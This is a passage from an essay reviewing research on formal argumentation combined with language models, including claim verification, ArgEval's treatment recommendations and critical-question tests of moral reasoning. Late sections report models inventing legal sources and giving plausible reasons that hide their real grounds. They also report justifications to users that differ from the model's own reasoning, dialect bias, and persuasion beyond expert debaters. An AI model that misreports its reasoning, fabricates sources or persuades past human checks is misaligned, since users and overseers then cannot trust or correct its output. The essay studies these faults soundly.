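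Trust is also a questionable goal. The experiment measured whether people followed the advice, but a convincing explanation of wrong advice could stop a real victim from reporting a crime. A better test would give some participants incorrect advice, such as advice based on a misread fact, and see whether the explanation helped them notice the error. An explanation that helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice would be much more valuable than one that only made them more compliant.

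The complainant can reject the advice by filing a report, and a case worker then decides whether to treat it as fraud. This is a strong safeguard, but it doesn't depend on argumentation. Police work on crimes falls under a separate EU directive, so the safeguard doesn't come from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions either. The arguments help the complainant see which fact was missing and correct the system if it misread his story. But if he thinks the rules themselves are wrong, for instance that a false name should also count as deception, the system's questions give him no way to say so. He would have to persuade the case worker, and only the police could add the rule for later complainants.

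## What changes when language models supply the arguments?

In 2017, Verheij predicted that argumentation systems would close the gap between knowledge systems and data systems by 2025. The gap has narrowed, but largely through language models. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a data system that can write arguments for or against almost any claim. It doesn't build an argumentation framework, so no separate step determines which of its arguments survive the objections.

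Henry Prakken, one of the developers of ASPIC+, recalls in *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?* (2024) that he made a similar forecast in 2018. He wrote then that lawyers might soon have a computer as a sparring partner. He expected programs to extract facts and rules from legal texts and then reason with them formally. After ChatGPT arrived, he had to ask himself whether his kind of research was out of date.

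One of his examples shows why language models are attractive. A law barred late applications for a benefit unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse. The designers of a rule-based system decided that late applicants had an excuse only if they were at most seven days late. A judge would look at the circumstances. If a court had once excused an applicant who was ill, a lawyer could argue about whether to excuse a parent whose child was ill. Somebody has to enter such arguments for every vague term in the law before an argumentation system can evaluate them, and a language model can write them in seconds.

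In exchange, designers lose much of their ability to check the system. Experts can inspect the knowledge in a knowledge system and how the system applies it, and its formal output has only one meaning. With a language model they can do little more than test the output, and Prakken thinks nobody yet knows how to do this properly for legal arguments. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam, while ChatGPT failed Brazilian and Portuguese ones. But an exam mark measures the quality of an argument only indirectly, and the answers may have been in the model's training data.

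Those models are now old, and Prakken accepted that later ones might become reliable enough to argue unaided. He thought formal argumentation would be useful either way. Until models are that reliable, a knowledge-based program should do the reasoning, and a language model should translate between ordinary and formal language. If models do argue unaided, researchers can use theories of argument to guide them and to check what they write.

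### Putting a model's arguments into a framework

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give the language model a larger role than Prakken does. It supplies the arguments from its own knowledge, and a formal method then evaluates them. To decide whether a claim is true, their system takes three steps:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt tells it to write none if it has no convincing argument for that side.
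2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. It can score the claim too, or the claim can start at a neutral 0.5.
3. A program computes the final strength of the claim with DF-QuAD, the gradual semantics from the alibi example. If the strength is above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and against each of its first two arguments.

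One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model Mixtral answered "false" both when asked directly and when prompted to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). Within the framework, Mixtral supported the claim by arguing that Kepler's works were once controversial, and attacked it by pointing to the lack of precise historical records. It scored these arguments 0.85 and 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, which implies that it started at about 0.71.

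A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument. The last two rows of this table are invented:

| Change | Support | Attack | Strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 + 0.29 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.75 | True |
| The user lowers the support to 0.30, because a book can be controversial without anyone banning it | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.71 − 0.71 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.43 | False |
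| The user finds a relevant historical record and enters it as an objection to the attack, with a score of 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.71 + 0.29 × (0.85 − 0.14) = 0.92 | True |

In one example from the tests, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument. Lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never have the opposite of their intended effect. For example, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, cannot make the claim weaker. By contrast, a user who objects to a chatbot in conversation cannot know what effect the objection will have. A change may still have no effect, because if one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1 whatever the others score. The proof also applies to bad objections, so a user who lowers the score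 of a true and relevant argument can also move the verdict.

### Do the arguments make the verdicts more accurate?

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set contains common misconceptions, another requires several steps of reasoning, and the third comes from medical exams. These are the average accuracies over the seven models, with one argument on each side of the claim:

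| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Asking for a confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Arguments, with the model's own score for the claim | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Arguments, with a neutral score for the claim | 67% | 60% | 55% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought and adds explanations that users can contest. That conclusion is fair, although the method scores four points lower than chain of thought on medical claims. With GPT-4o, a stronger model that they tried only on medicine, the method scored 83 per cent, compared with 85 for both a direct question and chain of thought.

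The arguments seem to contribute little. Asking the model how confident it is in the claim, without any arguments, works almost as well. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy falls by 3 to 7 percentage points. Much of the method's success therefore comes from the model's initial confidence in the claim (0.71 in the Kepler example), which no argument in the framework explains.

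### Correcting more than one case

If a user corrects the verdict on Kepler, the correction won't carry over to the next claim with the same kind of error, because the model writes new arguments for each claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, a system that builds its arguments once and then reuses them.

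They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first reads four clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments, and builds a general framework of arguments for and against each one. Each argument has a condition that determines which patients it applies to. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of how well they can function. For each patient, the model only has to extract the relevant facts from a description. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and uses DF-QuAD to compute the strength of each treatment.

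The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments. An algorithm that an oncologist had helped to design labelled each of the 3,240 combinations as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. These are the percentages of labels that each method matched with two different language models:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New arguments for each patient (four versions) | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
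| ArgEval (eight versions) | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

ArgEval's range is wide because a fault in a general framework affects every patient, so small differences in how the model builds the framework matter a great deal. A correction can also affect every patient. Dejl and colleagues took a version that matched 80.1 per cent of the labels and looked at one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, for whom ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments too high. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about a long course of radiotherapy, and clarified two descriptions so that the model would recognise when the tumour's location rules out surgery. The match rate for all patients rose to 87.8 per cent, or about 250 more correct labels.

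This is good evidence that one correction can fix many cases. The system's accuracy is less impressive, because after the correction it got only three more labels right, out of 3,240, than the same language model without any arguments. Dejl and colleagues also chose the case and made the corrections themselves, moving the score for the long radiotherapy course to just below 0.5, the threshold at which the label changes. A hospital would have to decide who may make such changes, since a doctor who misunderstood one patient's case could worsen the advice for hundreds of others. It could reduce this risk by testing every proposed change on past cases first.

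### Training a model to score arguments

In these systems, the base scores are the numbers the language model gives when asked. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores instead. It also adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims whose final strength is between one third and two thirds. The claim being judged always starts at 0.5, so the model's own rating of it can no longer directly affect the verdict.

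Suppose a claim is false, and the model has written a supporting argument with a score of 0.8 and an attacking one with a score of 0.5. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, which leads to the verdict "uncertain". The target for a false claim is 0, so the error is 0.65² ≈ 0.42. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the training program can calculate how a small change in each score affects this error. It then adjusts the scoring model to give arguments like the supporting one a lower score and arguments like the attacking one a higher score.

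They tested this with the model Qwen3-8B on 750 claims from existing datasets and 1,746 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC collection. The AVeriTeC figures average the accuracies on true, false and uncertain claims. Guessing would score about 33 per cent on both. The last column shows how well the scores agree with an expected ranking of arguments by quality, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | 750 claims | AVeriTeC | Agreement on quality |
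|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no extra training | 63.5% | 45.4% | |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% | |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% | |
| Arguments with untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.88 |
| Arguments with scores trained on verdicts | 67.7% | 46.0% | 0.71 |
| Arguments with scores also trained for ranking and consistency | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.92 |

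Training made the method competitive with direct answers. The trained method had the highest accuracy on the 750 claims, but not on AVeriTeC. Training the model to write better arguments helped much less than training the scores, and doing both was no better than the best result from training the scores alone.

In the last column, the scores that gave the best verdicts on the 750 claims were worse measures of argument quality than the untrained scores. This can happen because training rewards any score that leads to the right verdict, so it will lower the score of a good argument for a false claim. A user who reads that score as a judgment of the argument would be misled, even though the verdict is correct. The extra training on rankings mostly solves this, but on the 750 claims it also removes the gain in accuracy.

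The "uncertain" verdict also has a weakness, since DF-QuAD does not distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence. The difference matters to someone deciding what to do next, because more research could help with missing evidence but may not resolve a real conflict.

### Precedents without hand-made factors

HYPO and CATO need people to describe every precedent in terms of dimensions or factors. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, try to avoid this work. Their starting method treats each past case as an argument. A case attacks another if it has the opposite outcome and contains all of the other's factors plus at least one more, unless a third case with the attacking case's outcome has a set of factors that falls between the two.

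Suppose a bank approves credit cards by default and has two past cases. It rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and an insufficient income but had been in stable employment for a long time. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The program reasons as follows:

1. The rejected case attacks the default, because it is more specific and had the opposite outcome.
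2. The approved case attacks the rejected case for the same reason.
3. The approved case involves an insufficient income and long employment, which the new applicant does not have. It is therefore irrelevant, and the new case attacks it.
4. Nothing attacks the new case, so the approved case is out, the rejected case is in and the default is out. The bank rejects the application.

In the new version, the past cases remain ordinary text, and a person lists only the new applicant's factors. For each past case, a language model checks whether these factors cover everything relevant in the text and, if they do, identifies which ones the text contains. The program then builds the framework from the model's answers. This saves work, and the bank can keep the text of its past cases private.

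Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications with up to ten factors. They compared it with giving the model all the cases in a single prompt. Each figure below is the accuracy of GPT-4o on 50 new cases, using the better of two single prompts:

| Factors in the new case | Default is rejection: single prompt | Default is rejection: framework | Default is approval: single prompt | Default is approval: framework |
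|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 24% | 60% | 46% |
| 8 | 52% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| 10 | 28% | 98% | 80% | 96% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. Another explanation fits the figures at least as well, which is that the language model tended to call past cases relevant when they weren't. A new case with all ten factors includes all the factors of any possible past case, so "relevant" is always the right answer. A new case with six factors does this for only about one possible past case in 16, so the same bias leads to many mistakes. A real applicant is also unlikely to have all ten factors, since they include both consistent payments on existing loans and a history of late payments.

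The framework thus works very well if the language model describes the cases correctly, but fails otherwise. A lawyer would have the same concern about a program that cites the right rule for combining precedents but misidentifies which precedents apply.

### How well do models argue by themselves?

Researchers have also tried to improve a model's legal arguments through the prompt alone. Prakken describes an experiment in which GPT-3 classified legal stories better when the prompt explained the legal syllogism, which applies a rule to facts. In another, researchers told ChatGPT to identify the issue, state the rule, apply it and draw a conclusion, as American law students learn to do. It performed poorly, and the researchers did not measure whether it had followed the method. Prakken thinks both prompts are too simple because they don't explain how to apply a rule with vague terms. Neither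 would help a model decide whether a child's illness is a reasonable excuse, for example.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that collects 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. The tasks fall into five groups: finding arguments in text, identifying perspectives, judging quality, analysing reasoning, and writing arguments. In one task, a model decides whether revising a claim could improve it. In another, it chooses which of two unstated assumptions connects a reason to a claim. Ajjour and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and ten models with openly available weights.

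Results for all but the writing tasks are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. A perfect score is 1. Without examples in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35 for finding arguments, 0.36 for perspectives, 0.37 for quality and 0.29 for reasoning. Chain of thought raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average score from 0.41 to 0.45. Fine-tuning models on some argumentation tasks did not prepare them well for new ones.

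These low scores are not percentages of bad arguments. A single extra word counts as a mistake when a model has to mark the parts of a text that contain an argument, and some fallacy tasks require a choice between 13 labels. The benchmark also doesn't cover the strongest current models. The poor reasoning score is the most relevant here because that group of tasks includes recognising argument schemes and fallacies, and a program that misidentifies a scheme will generate the wrong critical questions.

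The same DeepSeek model scored 0.82 at writing arguments, but this score measures how close the text is in meaning to an argument in the dataset. A model could lose points for finding a better counterargument than the human author did. Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that such automatic measures have limits, and added a manual evaluation.

### Can models ask and answer critical questions?

Critical questions can guide a model while it writes arguments. Dejl and colleagues worked with a medical expert to write a new argument scheme for ArgEval, in which an intervention is recommended if it brings a net benefit and no incompatible alternative is better. Its three critical questions are whether the patient is free of contraindications, whether the guidelines establish a benefit, and whether there is no better alternative. Including the scheme in the prompt improved the match rate in six of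 eight comparisons. The effects ranged from a gain of 25 percentage points to a loss of 15, so a designer cannot assume that a sensible list of questions will help.

In September 2026, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used critical questions to test arguments that models had already written. They wanted a way to evaluate moral reasoning without an answer key. Their test uses 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred action, and has four phases:

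1. A model gives its verdict on a dilemma and justifies it. The researchers also record the reasoning that came before the verdict.
2. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the argument scheme in each text and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The first model answers the questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers. They judge whether the claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, much as Johnson and Blair proposed for arguments between people.

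Suppose a model cites honesty as its reason for advising someone to report a colleague who steals food for his children. A critical question might be whether speaking to the colleague first would serve honesty just as well. The model can keep its advice, but it loses points if its answer ignores the alternative or contradicts what it said before.

The nine models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine scored well above the minimum for defending their views. Most failures came from reasons too weak to support the conclusion. Such answers also contained more hedging, but their length made no clear difference. This may mean that models hedge when they have no good reason. But hedging can also be honest in a dilemma without a clear answer, and the judges may have marked it down.

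Every model for which Henselmans and colleagues could make the comparison defended its earlier reasoning better than the justification it gave the user. Each of these models also used different schemes in the two texts in at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas. For example, a model might reason from the likely consequences and then justify the same verdict by appealing to an established rule. This is worrying if the user has to rely on the justification. But a verdict can have several good reasons, and Claude may sometimes have misclassified the schemes, so the difference doesn't prove deception.

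The two judges agreed on 89.6 per cent of their decisions about whether an answer had failed, and people settled the disagreements. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with moral philosophers, since both models may miss the same failures. Claude also chose the questions for every model, including itself. A more basic limit is that Henselmans and colleagues designed the method to measure how well a model defends its verdict, so two models with opposite verdicts can both score highly. A skilful defence of a cruel decision could also score highly if it contained no false premise or contradiction.

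Changes in a model's position are also difficult to assess. Critical thinking includes giving up a position after a good objection, but discussion is pointless if the model gives way to every objection. Henselmans and colleagues therefore record whether a model's position stays stable but don't count a change as a failure.

### Are the arguments true, complete and the model's real reasons?

DF-QuAD always gives the same result for the same arguments and scores, and anyone can check that result, but the arguments themselves may be false. A model could invent a court decision, use it to support a claim, and score the argument 0.9. Prakken cites tests in which GPT-4 gave false legal information or sources in 43 per cent of its answers. Commercial tools that first search for legal sources did so in 17 to 33 per cent. Current models may do much better, but the comparison suggests that models invent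 less when given sources, though they still do it.

ArgEval follows this approach by linking each treatment to the guideline passages that mention it, so a doctor can look them up. The system with trained scores has no such links, and Freedman and colleagues say it would need them for practical use because it currently relies on what the model learned in training. But links to sources cannot prevent every error. In the thalamus case, ArgEval correctly extracted the conditions for avoiding surgery from the guidelines but failed to detect that the patient met them.

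A missing argument is harder to notice than a false one. The system from 2024 writes at most one argument on each side, so an important objection may never appear. Asking for more arguments does not seem to help. The deeper version adds four more, but its average accuracy was the same or about one point lower on all three sets of claims. Critical questions are a better remedy in principle because they direct attention to known weaknesses, but ArgEval's mixed results show that the model still has to answer them well. A user who knows the subject can add missing arguments.

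It is also hard to tell whether the arguments a language model gives are its real grounds. Older data systems gave no arguments. Prakken describes a program that predicted with 79 per cent accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. In follow-up research, the most predictive phrases included "district prosecution office", which is not a legal reason. Language models give proper legal reasons, but these may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Prakken reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 was given a series of multiple-choice questions to which the answer was always A. It then chose A for a new question even when B was correct, and gave a plausible reason that did not mention the pattern.

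Freedman and colleagues describe their explanations as "faithful by construction". This is true of the step from the scores to the verdict, since the program uses nothing else, but not of the earlier step, in which a neural network produces the arguments and scores. Another study that Prakken cites found that GPT-4 judged people more harshly when they used African American English, and was more likely to consider them guilty of crimes. If a model with this bias scored a witness's testimony at 0.4 because of her dialect, the framework would show the score but not the reason for it.

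ArgEval offers some protection here because it fixes the arguments and scores before it processes a patient's description. The wording of the description can then affect the result only by changing which facts the model extracts, and a doctor can check those. Researchers can also test for hidden influences by changing a detail that should not matter. The glioblastoma cases include the patient's sex because it normally has no effect on the choice of treatment. For the trained scores, Freedman and colleagues measured whether rewording an argument changed its score. Their extra training reduced the variance between reworded versions from 0.013 to 0.005, although consistent scores can still be wrong.

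All these systems rely on a person to find the remaining mistakes, but there is little evidence that people can do this reliably. Freedman and colleagues planned user tests in 2024 and still listed them as future work in 2026. Dejl and colleagues also list them as future work. The published corrections come from researchers who knew the systems well. A doctor or claims officer would have less time and might find a fluent argument convincing. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters, so it is risky to judge whether an argument is sound by a reader's impression of it.

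Debate between models offers a different safeguard. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a third model decides who is right. The judge doesn't compute the verdict with a formal semantics, so it can reflect factors that nobody has expressed as a score. Each debater also has an incentive to expose the other's false claims and omissions, which a single model writing both sides lacks. According to Henselmans and colleagues, debate has helped judges find correct answers in reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. But those experiments had an answer key, which moral dilemmas lack. A dishonest debater can also avoid giving clear answers about the weak parts of its case. The judge's decision is also harder to contest than a computed verdict. A patient can ask a hospital to change one argument in a framework and recalculate, but a new debate might go differently for reasons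 unrelated to the patient's objection.
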